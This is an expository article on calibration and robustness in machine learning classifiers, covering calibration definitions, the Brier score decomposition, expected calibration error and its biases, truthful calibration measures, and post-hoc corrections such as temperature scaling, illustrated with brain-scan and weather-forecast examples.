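# Calibration and robustness as design requirements for machine learning systems that report uncertainty

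## What calibration and robustness mean for a classifier

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as emails into spam or not spam. Most classifiers built with machine learning also give each answer a confidence, a number that should be the probability that the answer is right. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Its calibration is robust if this match lasts when the inputs change, whether by accident or through tampering.

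A classifier's reported confidence matters because people act on it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that nobody may think to question a wrong answer reported with 95% confidence, whereas a report of high uncertainty gives a person the chance to step in.

### One scan, from logits to confidence

Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, built a classifier from 7,200 public images. It sorts MRI scans of the brain into four classes (glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour, no tumour) and passes the uncertain ones to a radiologist. Declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, is called abstention. The idea is older than deep networks, and *Answer or Defer?* (2026) traces it to Chow's reject option, a formal account of the trade-off between errors and refusals.

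*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a full-scale example from breast screening, a Dutch study of 41,469 mammograms. Software classified an exam alone when its output was certain enough, and two radiologists read the rest. The software handled 38% of the exams, and the cancer detection rate was nearly unchanged, at 6.6 per thousand compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading. However, the researchers used old exams, so no radiologist worked under the scheme, and handing over a case can affect the clinician's judgment. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical models that take both images and text, cites evidence that clinicians who learn that a model abstained miss more diagnoses than clinicians with no model.

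Now follow a single brain scan. The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. Suppose they are 3.0 for glioma, 1.1 for meningioma, and 0 for each of the other two. The softmax function turns logits $z_1, \dots, z_4$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3} + e^{z_4}}$$

The exponentials are 20.1, 3.0, 1 and 1, which add up to 25.1. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.80, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.04, so the answer is glioma, with 80% confidence. If the rule is to send anything under 90% to the radiologist, this scan goes to the radiologist.

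Softmax guarantees only that the scores are positive and sum to one, so the 0.80 in that arithmetic need not be a true probability. Doubling all four logits leaves the answer as glioma but raises the confidence to 97%, high enough that the radiologist never sees the scan. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, add that the scores cannot express "none of the above". In their example, a zip code reader shown a squashed bug still divides its probability among the ten digits. An MRI of a knee would likewise get four brain-tumour probabilities that sum to one.

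### Three strengths of calibration

The basic definition is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so it cannot be perfectly calibrated unless its confidence is 0 or 1, as Lane (2025) observes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Ten predictions at 70% confidence are perfectly calibrated if seven are right. If fewer than seven in ten are right, the classifier is overconfident, and if more are, it is underconfident. Both happen in medical imaging. Every model that *CalibCause* (2026) compares for grading diabetic eye disease was overconfident before correction, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 17 to 27 percentage points. Sharma's brain-scan networks were mildly underconfident.

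*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) sets out three definitions of calibration, of differing strength, for classifiers with more than two classes. Below, $S_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $k$, and $Y$ is the true class.

Confidence calibration, as defined above, considers only the top answer, so errors on different classes can cancel out. Suppose a classifier reports 80% confidence on a set of scans, answering "glioma" for half and "no tumour" for the rest, and is right on 70% of the first group and 90% of the second. It is right on 80% overall, so it meets the definition on these scans. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) proposes requiring confidence to match accuracy separately for each predicted class, which is probably what a doctor reading "glioma, 80%" would assume.

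Classwise calibration requires $P(Y = k \mid S_k = s) = s$ for every class $k$, not only the top-ranked one. The scan reader needs something like this when some mistakes are worse than others. Silva Filho and colleagues give the rule for two outcomes: act when the probability exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. A scan rated "no tumour, 85%" should then still go forward for more tests, because the 15% left for the tumour classes is above the threshold, and that decision depends on the 15% being accurate.

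Multiclass calibration is the strongest. Among all scans that receive exactly the vector (0.80, 0.12, 0.04, 0.04), the true classes must occur in those proportions: $P(Y = k \mid S = s) = s_k$ for all $k$ at once. A classifier can be classwise calibrated and still fail here, since the 4% for pituitary tumours may be right on average over all scans that get 4%, yet really be 8% for scans with this particular vector and lower for others. (The middle definition does not quite contain the weakest one. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a set of 40 cases that is classwise calibrated, but in which the answers with 40% confidence are right only 35% of the time.)

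Lane argues that the full vector could matter in safety-critical work, where an unlikely outcome may be the dangerous one. But *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* describes the strongest form of calibration as infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five classes. Four probabilities rounded to the nearest 10% can form 286 different vectors. Sharma's test set has 1,112 images, or about four per vector, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

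### Calibrated is not the same as useful

Three forecasters predict rain in a place where it rains on half of all days. The first says 50% every day. The second says 90% on some days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on exactly 90% and 10% of those days, respectively. The third says 100% whenever the second says 90%, and 0% whenever the second says 10%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), so lower is better. It ranks the forecasters as follows.

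| Forecasts | Brier score | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100% or 0% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The 50% forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) warns that calibrated probabilities can be too uniform to base decisions on. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, cite a theorem of Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

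The two right-hand columns come from a short piece of algebra. Suppose it really rains on a fraction $q$ of the days on which the forecast is $s$. The average squared error on those days is

$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $(s-q)^2$ is calibration error, which measures the gap between the stated probability and the actual rate. For the 100% forecasts it is $(1-0.9)^2 = 0.01$. The term $q(1-q)$ is refinement error, which depends only on how well the forecaster sorts wet days from dry ones. It is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for both forecasters who sort the days.

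The same line shows why the Brier score is a proper loss, meaning a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true probability. The first term is zero only when $s = q$, and the second does not depend on $s$. Many reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead of the square, its expected value at $q = 0.9$ is $0.9 - 0.8s$, which is lowest when the forecaster states 100%.

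Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but it ranks the forecasters differently. The 90/10 forecaster gets 0.33 and the 50% forecaster gets 0.69. The 100/0 forecaster gets infinity because it gave zero probability to something that then happened. Under any proper loss, forecasters do best on average by reporting their honest probabilities, but the penalty for a given misreport can vary greatly from one loss to another. The split carries over to all proper losses. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) gives the general formula, in which a distance tied to the chosen loss replaces the squared gap.

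Calibration error is easy to remove once the actual rates are known. Replacing every "100%" with "90%" and every "0%" with "10%" turns the 100/0 forecaster into the 90/10 forecaster. Relabelling cannot help the 50% forecaster, whose forecasts don't distinguish between the days. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that a classifier's score compresses the input, and that adjusting the score afterwards cannot recover the information lost.

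Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten cases and three classes, in which every part of the score can be calculated. The Brier score, summed over classes, is 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration error and 0.52 is refinement error. The best possible model would still score 0.45, because the inputs don't fully determine the class. Recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's confidence with a function fitted on held-out labelled data, could remove the 0.19. A better model could remove another 0.07 by distinguishing inputs that the present one treats alike.

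The scan reader can defer to a radiologist in two ways. A hospital can send the radiologist the least certain 5% of scans, which requires only that the classifier rank scans well by confidence. Sharma's networks did this while still underconfident, and accuracy on the remaining scans rose from about 96% to 98%. A hospital that will accept at most one error in ten can instead send every scan below 90% confidence, but then scans given 90% confidence must be classified correctly about 90% of the time.

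Training with a proper loss, such as the log loss usually used for neural networks, does not guarantee good calibration. Properness concerns the expected penalty over the whole population, but training lowers the average penalty on a finite set of examples, which a large network may come close to memorising. Rudner and Toner concede that log loss discourages confident errors on the training data to some extent, but deny that good calibration necessarily follows. A large part of the dispute about methods is over how far training with log loss produces good calibration in practice.

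### Where the ideas came from

Weather forecasters worked on calibration before machine learning researchers did. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck compared 123 rain forecasts with how often it rained. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that gave forecasters at the US Weather Bureau no reason to hedge. His version ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale for two outcomes, and he warned that a good match between forecast and observed rates does not show how useful the forecasts are. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Winkler and Murphy had defined proper scoring by 1968. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) credits Sanders (1963) with the two-part split and Murphy (1973) with dividing the refinement part into the variability of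 the event minus the part that the forecasts explain (for the 90/10 forecaster, 0.25 − 0.16). In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that a forecaster who obeys the rules of probability must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid took this as a problem for the theory, since no realistic forecaster has that certainty.

### When the data change

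All the definitions above refer to some population of inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data it was trained and calibrated on. Rudner and Toner's examples are a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then driven in snow in Boston, and a medical classifier moved to a hospital with different equipment.

Distribution shift can ruin calibration even when every image looks familiar. Suppose half the scans in the calibration data show a tumour, and the classifier is right 80% of the time when it reports "tumour, 80%", which is odds of four to one. If the classifier moves to a clinic where one scan in ten shows a tumour, and tumours and healthy brains look the same as before, the odds for the same score fall to four to nine. The 80% report is then right 31% of the time. No fixed confidence short of certainty can be correct in both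 places, so correcting the score requires outside information about the new population.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model err or misstate its confidence. Unlike shift, it involves an opponent who is searching for the model's weaknesses. In the scan reader, faint changes to the pixels might turn "glioma" into "no tumour", or they might leave the answer unchanged and alter only the confidence. Raising the confidence could keep a wrong answer from being sent to the radiologist, while lowering it could send the radiologist a large number of easy scans. A check on accuracy would miss an attack that changes only the confidence.

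Calibration is robust if it holds across a stated range of shifts and manipulations, as well as on data like those used to fit it. The range has to be stated because, as the clinic example shows, calibration cannot hold under every change.

### Requirement or repair

A design requirement specifies, before training, the population, the strength of calibration, the largest tolerable gap, the changes the model must withstand, and what happens to a case when confidence is low. A repair starts from a finished model and whatever labelled data are left. A team may use a repair to meet the requirement. Sharma describes calibrated uncertainty as a primary design objective rather than something "bolted on after the fact", but the system reached its best calibration through temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number fitted after training.

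A repair cannot supply the right data. Sharma's images have no record of hospital or scanner, and a planned test on unfamiliar images never took place because there were none to use. An early version of the system also scored 98.9% accuracy, partly because the test set contained near-copies of its training images. When each group of near-copies was kept on one side of the split, accuracy was about 96%. A calibration set, the held-out data used to fit a correction or a guarantee, would be misleading in the same way if it had the same leak.

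Researchers hold four main views on how to get calibrated confidence. Some train for accuracy and then correct the confidence by recalibration. Others think good ordinary training is enough, and can point to work cited by Lane in which recent networks were among the best calibrated. A third group builds calibration in through the loss, the architecture, or the averaging of several networks. A fourth group replaces the single answer with a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers, and gives a statistical guarantee of coverage, which is how often such sets contain the right answer. Rudner and Toner stress that this guarantee holds only if the data do not shift.

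## How miscalibration is measured

To compare these four approaches, researchers need to measure how far a classifier is from being calibrated. Most use expected calibration error, which has well-known faults but no generally accepted replacement.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

A reliability diagram groups a model's predictions by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie near the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, warn that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each group contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent three predictions or three thousand. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, suggest printing each group's share of the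 predictions on the chart. They also describe drawing a separate diagram for each class, which shows more but is impractical for ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, in which larger groups count for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

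Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$, and $n$ is the total. Take 100 predictions at three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.07, or 7 percentage points. ECE measures the size of each gap, not its direction. If the model had been right on 24 of the 30 predictions at 0.75, it would have been underconfident there, but the ECE would still be 0.07.

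For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group. Here it is 0.11. But a tiny group can determine the maximum. If a group contained only two predictions, both made at 55% confidence and both wrong, the maximum would rise to 0.55, even though a perfectly calibrated model would get both wrong about 20% of the time.

### Error from chance alone

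Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence. The number of right answers will rarely be exactly 80. For a group of $n$ predictions at confidence $p$, the expected size of the gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, chance produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 3.2 percentage points for 100 predictions at 80%, and 0.3 points for 10,000. Averaging over many groups doesn't remove this error, because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, which prevents positive and negative gaps from canceling.

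Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect on realistic data. They copied the spread of confidences from an image classifier, simulated outcomes so that the model was perfectly calibrated, and computed ECE on samples of 200 with the customary 15 groups. Across a million repetitions, ECE was systematically large. They also found that the upward bias grows as a model's true error shrinks, which makes it hard to show that a method has nearly removed the error.

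In another simulation, which allowed false alarms 5% of the time, Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a calibration error of 2 percentage points. With fewer than 500 predictions, they could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. Sharma's brain-scan test set has 1,112 images, so the mild underconfidence found there could be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Error that grouping conceals

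Grouping can also make the error look too small. Suppose half of the predictions between 90% and 100% have 92% confidence and are always right, while the other half have 98% confidence and are right 90% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the group shows no gap, although confidence and accuracy differ by 8 points in each half.

In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, grouping predictions can lower the measured error but never raise it. For any choice of groups, they could construct a case with zero measured error and a true error of at least 0.49. They also found the effect in practice when they recalibrated an ImageNet network and measured its error on 25,000 images. With 15 groups the measured error was about 0.02, but measuring with finer groups showed that the true error was at least twice that.

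*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) distinguishes binning bias, which comes from grouping predictions, from statistical bias, which comes from a limited test set. Smaller groups reduce binning bias but increase statistical bias. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of groups grows with the test set but also depends on the model, so 15 groups cannot be best for every model and test set.

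The choice of group boundaries also matters. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) observed in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that networks tend to be very confident, so most predictions fall into the top one or two groups when the groups have equal width. The alternative is to give each group the same number of predictions, which Roelofs and colleagues found consistently reduced the bias.

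The choice of measure can reverse which of two correction methods appears better. Nixon and colleagues corrected an ImageNet classifier once with all classes pooled and once with a separate correction for each class. They scored both results with ordinary ECE and with a version that computes the gaps for each class before averaging.

| ImageNet classifier | ECE | Class-by-class ECE |
|---|---|---|
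| No correction | 0.067 | 0.224 |
| Pooled correction | 0.015 | 0.181 |
| Separate correction per class | 0.083 | 0.156 |

The separate correction scores worse than no correction on ordinary ECE, but best of the three on the class-by-class measure. Each correction does best on the measure that resembles it, so a researcher who designs a method around ECE and then reports ECE will probably overstate how well the method works.

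### Corrected estimators

Chance enlarges the gaps by a roughly predictable amount, which a researcher can subtract. Kumar and colleagues use a formula from meteorology that works with squared gaps. For a group of $n_m$ predictions with confidence $c_m$ and accuracy $a_m$, the corrected squared gap is

$$(c_m - a_m)^2 - \frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m - 1}$$

For the 100 predictions in the first table, the average squared gap is 0.0068, and its square root is about 8 percentage points. The correction reduces the average to 0.00065 and the square root to under 3 points. The model is almost certainly overconfident at 0.95, since a calibrated one would get 42 or fewer of 50 right only about three times in a thousand. But 100 predictions are too few to show how large the overall error is.

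The correction matters most when there are many groups. Kumar and colleagues proved that the required test set grows in proportion to the number of groups for the uncorrected estimate, but only in proportion to the square root of that number for the corrected one. Going from 10 groups to 1,000 therefore takes about ten times as much data with the correction, instead of a hundred times as much without it.

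*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a similar correction for ordinary ECE, which averages absolute gaps. The correction treats each group's accuracy as a draw from a bell curve around the observed value, calculates how much that variation enlarges the average gap, and subtracts that amount.

Roelofs and colleagues offer a different method that chooses the number of groups from the data. It starts with two groups of equal size and adds more as long as accuracy rises with confidence from one group to the next. This assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. In their simulations, the method had the least bias on realistic models, while the subtraction formula did better on perfectly calibrated ones. Both were better than standard ECE.

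### Distance from calibration

Even with unlimited data, exact calibration error can jump when the forecasts change only slightly. Suppose the forecast is a 0.5 chance of rain on each of two days, one of which turns out dry and the other wet. It rains on half of the days that get 0.5, so the error is 0. If the forecasts change to 0.49 for the dry day and 0.51 for the wet one, each forecast value covers a single day and is off by 0.49, so the error is 0.49. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows that grouping the forecasts doesn't give a stable answer either. With an odd number of equal-width groups, the two days share a group and the ECE is 0. With an even number, the boundary at 0.5 separates them and the ECE is 0.49.

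A neural network often gives every input a slightly different score, so each score comes with only one outcome. A single outcome is not enough to tell a true probability of 50% from a certainty that the model missed. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) shows that estimating the exact calibration error is therefore impossible in general. The error can still be bounded by assuming that accuracy doesn't swing up and down too much as confidence changes.

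Błasiok and colleagues propose a different quantity as the ground truth. The distance from calibration is how far the scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{dCE}(f) = \inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - g(x)|$$

In the two-day example, moving both forecasts back to 0.5 is enough, so the distance is only 0.01. In general this distance is hard to compute, and it depends on which inputs received which scores. The smooth calibration error needs only the scores and the outcomes:

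$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w(f(x))\,(y - f(x))\,\bigr]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The weight $w$ can be any function with values between −1 and 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. If $w$ could change freely, the best choice would be −1 at 0.49 and +1 at 0.51, and the formula would give the ECE of 0.49. With the slope limit, the two weights can differ by at most 0.02, which reduces the result to 0.005.

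Together, the bounds that Błasiok and colleagues proved give

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{smCE} \;\le\; \text{dCE} \;\le\; 4\sqrt{2\,\text{smCE}}$$

So if either goes to zero, the other does too. But the bounds are loose for ordinary values. A smooth calibration error of 0.01 guarantees only that the distance is between 0.005 and 0.57. Błasiok and colleagues also proved that the square root is unavoidable for any measure that uses only scores and outcomes. For people who want to keep using groups, they recommend adding the width of the widest group to the ECE, which gives an upper bound on the distance. For example, if the ECE is 0.02 and the groups are 0.1 wide, the distance is at most 0.12, ignoring sampling error.

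### Small errors and bad decisions

The jump in exact calibration error can reflect a real problem for people who act on the forecasts. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, adapted here to flights. Storms come on three days in four, and a forecaster gives a 74% chance of a storm on every stormy day and 76% on every clear day. The distance from calibration is at most 0.01, since a constant forecast of 75% would be perfectly calibrated. But an airline that cancels flights at 75% or above will fly through every storm and cancel on every clear day. The ECE of these forecasts is 0.385, which is a much better warning of this failure than the distance from calibration.

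Rossellini and colleagues therefore want a measure to be testable, meaning a finite sample gives a good estimate of it, and actionable, meaning a low value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable but not testable, and distance from calibration is the reverse. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure can have both properties if users take each probability at face value and the guarantee covers every possible decision.

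There are ways around this, but each has a drawback. Rossellini and colleagues' cutoff calibration error is the largest difference between the expected and actual number of events over any range of forecasts, as a share of all cases. For the airline it is 0.195. A low value guarantees that no rule for acting when the forecast is above some threshold would do much better than the one in use. The guarantee doesn't cover stranger rules, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%, on the grounds that nobody behaves like that.

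Bairaktari and colleagues object that limiting the rules also limits which kinds of miscalibration count. Their own measure covers all rules but requires users to round the probabilities suitably before acting. That seems reasonable, since users control their own rounding but not the model's errors. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a rank-based measure that is also meant to be testable and actionable.

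### What a perfect score can hide

A model can have zero calibration error by every measure above and still give most people the wrong probability. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a classifier that assigns a 60% probability of cancer to a group of patients, 60% of whom have it. But the group could consist of two equal halves, one in which every patient has cancer and one in which only 20% do. The classifier's estimate would then match the average for the group but be off by 40 percentage points for every patient.

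The grouping loss measures this. It is the part of a proper loss that comes from giving the same score to cases with different true probabilities. Under the Brier score it equals the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score, which for these patients is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The group's refinement error is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so the remaining 0.08 is uncertainty that even the best model could not remove. (In the ten-case example of Silva Filho and colleagues, the grouping loss was the 0.07 that a better model could have saved.)

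True probabilities are unknown, so the grouping loss is hard to measure. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for it. They use a decision tree to split predictions with similar confidence into regions where accuracy seems to differ, and check the differences on separate data. They then subtract the parts of those differences due to chance and to grouping slightly different scores.

They applied this to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photos, but most of the networks had a substantial amount on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object. One network, ConvNeXt, looked calibrated after recalibration but was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. As expected, recalibration left the grouping loss unchanged.

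How much harm this does depends on the decision. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) finds that when the calibrated probability is close to the threshold for acting, grouping loss does more harm than miscalibration. If doctors treat at 60%, the hidden difference matters for the patients described above. One response is to require calibration within groups of people or inputs, which the statistical methods discussed later are designed to guarantee.

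### ECE or a proper loss?

Some researchers prefer to report a proper loss, such as the Brier score or log loss, instead of ECE. A proper loss can be computed without grouping predictions, and its average over a test set is an unbiased estimate of its true value. It also includes grouping loss, which ECE does not measure.

The main objection is that a proper loss mixes calibration with everything else that affects predictions. The Brier score of the 100 predictions in the first table, counting each answer as right or wrong, is 0.187. Removing all of the measured calibration error would lower it only to 0.180, so a 7-point average gap in confidence has little effect on the score. A proper loss also has no natural target. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a Brier score of 0.15 may be the best possible on one problem and poor on another. ECE is in units of probability, and its ideal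 value is always zero, although chance can raise the measured value.

ECE has a worse problem when people use it to choose between models, because it can give a better score to a model as uninformative as the forecaster who says 50% every day. The model in the table is right 74 times out of 100. Replacing all its confidences with 74% lowers the ECE from 0.07 to 0, but makes the Brier score slightly worse, raising it from 0.187 to 0.192. It is probably sensible to use a proper loss to choose between models and a calibration measure to check whether the chosen model's probabilities can be taken literally. *V-ECE* (2026) links the two by defining calibration error as the part of a proper loss that recalibration removes.

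### Measures that a forecaster cannot game

A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes a forecaster's expected error. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, showed that earlier measures, including smooth calibration error and distance from calibration, are not truthful. In their example, the true probabilities vary between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who always reports 50% has an expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero on a large sample. One who reports each true probability has an ECE of at least one third, because every forecast is different and is compared with a single outcome. For all the earlier measures they considered, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the error, whatever the outcomes are.

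They then built a measure without this flaw, the averaged two-bin calibration error:

1. Pick a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and split the forecasts into those below it and those at or above it.
2. On each side, add up forecast minus outcome over all cases, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of cases.
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

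The important choice is in the third step, which does not divide each group's total by the group's size as the squared version of ECE does. With that division, chance adds a similar amount for every group, so a forecaster can lower the error by using fewer distinct forecasts. In the new measure, chance adds the same total however the cases are grouped, because the variances of independent outcomes add up. The forecaster gains nothing by merging forecasts, and honest reporting has the lowest expected error. The measure is also continuous. In the two-day example, the random cut-off falls between 0.49 and 0.51 only 2% of the time, so the result is about 0.002.

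This works when the forecaster submits all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes, as with a classifier on a fixed test set. Forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast have more opportunity to cheat. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) retells an example, shown here with 300 days. Each of the first 100 days has a 50% chance of rain, the next 100 are certain to be dry, and the last 100 are certain to have rain. Suppose it rains on 54 of the first 100 days. An honest forecaster has an ECE of 0.013. A dishonest one also reports 50% on eight of the days that are certain to be dry. It then rains on 54 of the 108 days with a 50% forecast, so the ECE is zero.

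Gokul and colleagues proved that any measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts on large samples will, in some situations, let a sequential forecaster gain by misreporting. They also constructed a measure for which the possible gain shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts. It starts with a measure such as smooth calibration error, subtracts an allowance for chance, and adds a small multiple of the squared error.

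Truthfulness can still conflict with the decision guarantees that Rossellini and colleagues wanted. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that in sequential forecasting, no calibration measure can at once be truthful, give calibrated forecasts a low error, and guarantee good decisions.

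## The case for correcting confidence after training

On this view, training should make a model good at telling classes apart, and a final step that needs little computation should set its confidence. Telling classes apart is the much larger job. To separate cats from dogs in colour photos of 32 by 32 pixels, a network has to learn patterns in 3,072 numbers per photo, while a correction to its confidence adjusts only the output scores, one for each class. The correction leaves the network unchanged, so people can apply it to a model that somebody else trained or that is already in use.

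Theory partly supports correcting confidence after training. A network that reached the lowest log loss possible for any function of the input would be calibrated, but real networks don't reach it. Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020) proved in *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* that finding the function of the network's outputs with the lowest log loss is enough for calibration, however poor the network. The proof assumes a perfect fit to the whole population, but in practice people fit the correction on a few thousand labelled cases.

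### Four ways to correct a score

Platt proposed the oldest of these methods in 1999. For two classes, a network produces one logit $z$ and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Platt scaling replaces this with

$$\sigma(az + b)$$

and picks the $a$ and $b$ that give the lowest log loss on the calibration set. The number $a$ stretches or shrinks all the logits, and $b$ shifts them towards one class. A logit of 2 normally gives 88%. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$ it gives 73%, and with $b = -0.5$ as well it gives 62%.

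Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan introduced in 2001, makes no assumption about the shape of the correction. It groups the calibration cases by score and replaces every score in a group with that group's share of positive cases. Isotonic regression, applied to calibration in 2002, adds the condition that the corrected probability never falls as the original score rises.

| Original score | Scans with a tumour | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
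|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Histogram binning now ranks the 0.6 scans below the 0.4 scans, probably by chance because the sample is small. Isotonic regression merges the two groups instead, which is safer but erases any real difference between them.

With more than two classes, the usual approach is to correct the confidence for each class separately, then rescale the results so that they sum to one. This may change which class the model predicts. In tests by Guo and colleagues, histogram binning raised the error rate of one ImageNet classifier from 23% to 48%, while isotonic regression raised it by less than a percentage point.

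Temperature scaling avoids this problem. It divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model's logits are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities at $T = 1$ are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's answer does too. Temperatures above 1 lower the confidence and temperatures below 1 raise it.

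The best temperature is again the one with the lowest log loss on the calibration set. Guo and colleagues show that at this temperature, the average logit of the true class equals the average expected under the predicted probabilities. Suppose every calibration case has the logits 4, 2 and 0 in some order. The expected average is then 3.70 at $T = 1$ and 3.15 at $T = 2$. If the actual average is 3.15, the fitted temperature is 2.

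### The 2017 experiments

Temperature scaling became the standard correction for neural networks after Guo and colleagues compared it with the alternatives in 2017. They trained image and document classifiers, fitted each correction on held-out data, and measured ECE on a separate test set. They trained one of the networks, a 110-layer ResNet, on 45,000 images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, and used another 5,000 for calibration.

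| Correction | Fitted numbers | ECE | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.53% | 27.83% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.26% | 27.83% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.32% | 27.82% |
| Histogram binning | varies | 2.66% | 34.78% |
| Isotonic regression | varies | 4.99% | 28.41% |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.49% | 38.77% |

Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling makes each corrected logit a weighted mix of all 100 original logits. It can do everything that temperature scaling can, but here it had two parameters to fit for every calibration image and overfitted badly. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class. Guo and colleagues concluded that the networks' miscalibration was simple, mostly the same overconfidence across all classes.

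Temperature scaling had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in 10 of the 19 tests, mostly on images. The results for documents were mixed, and on one collection of news articles, where the ECE was already below 1%, temperature scaling raised it very slightly.

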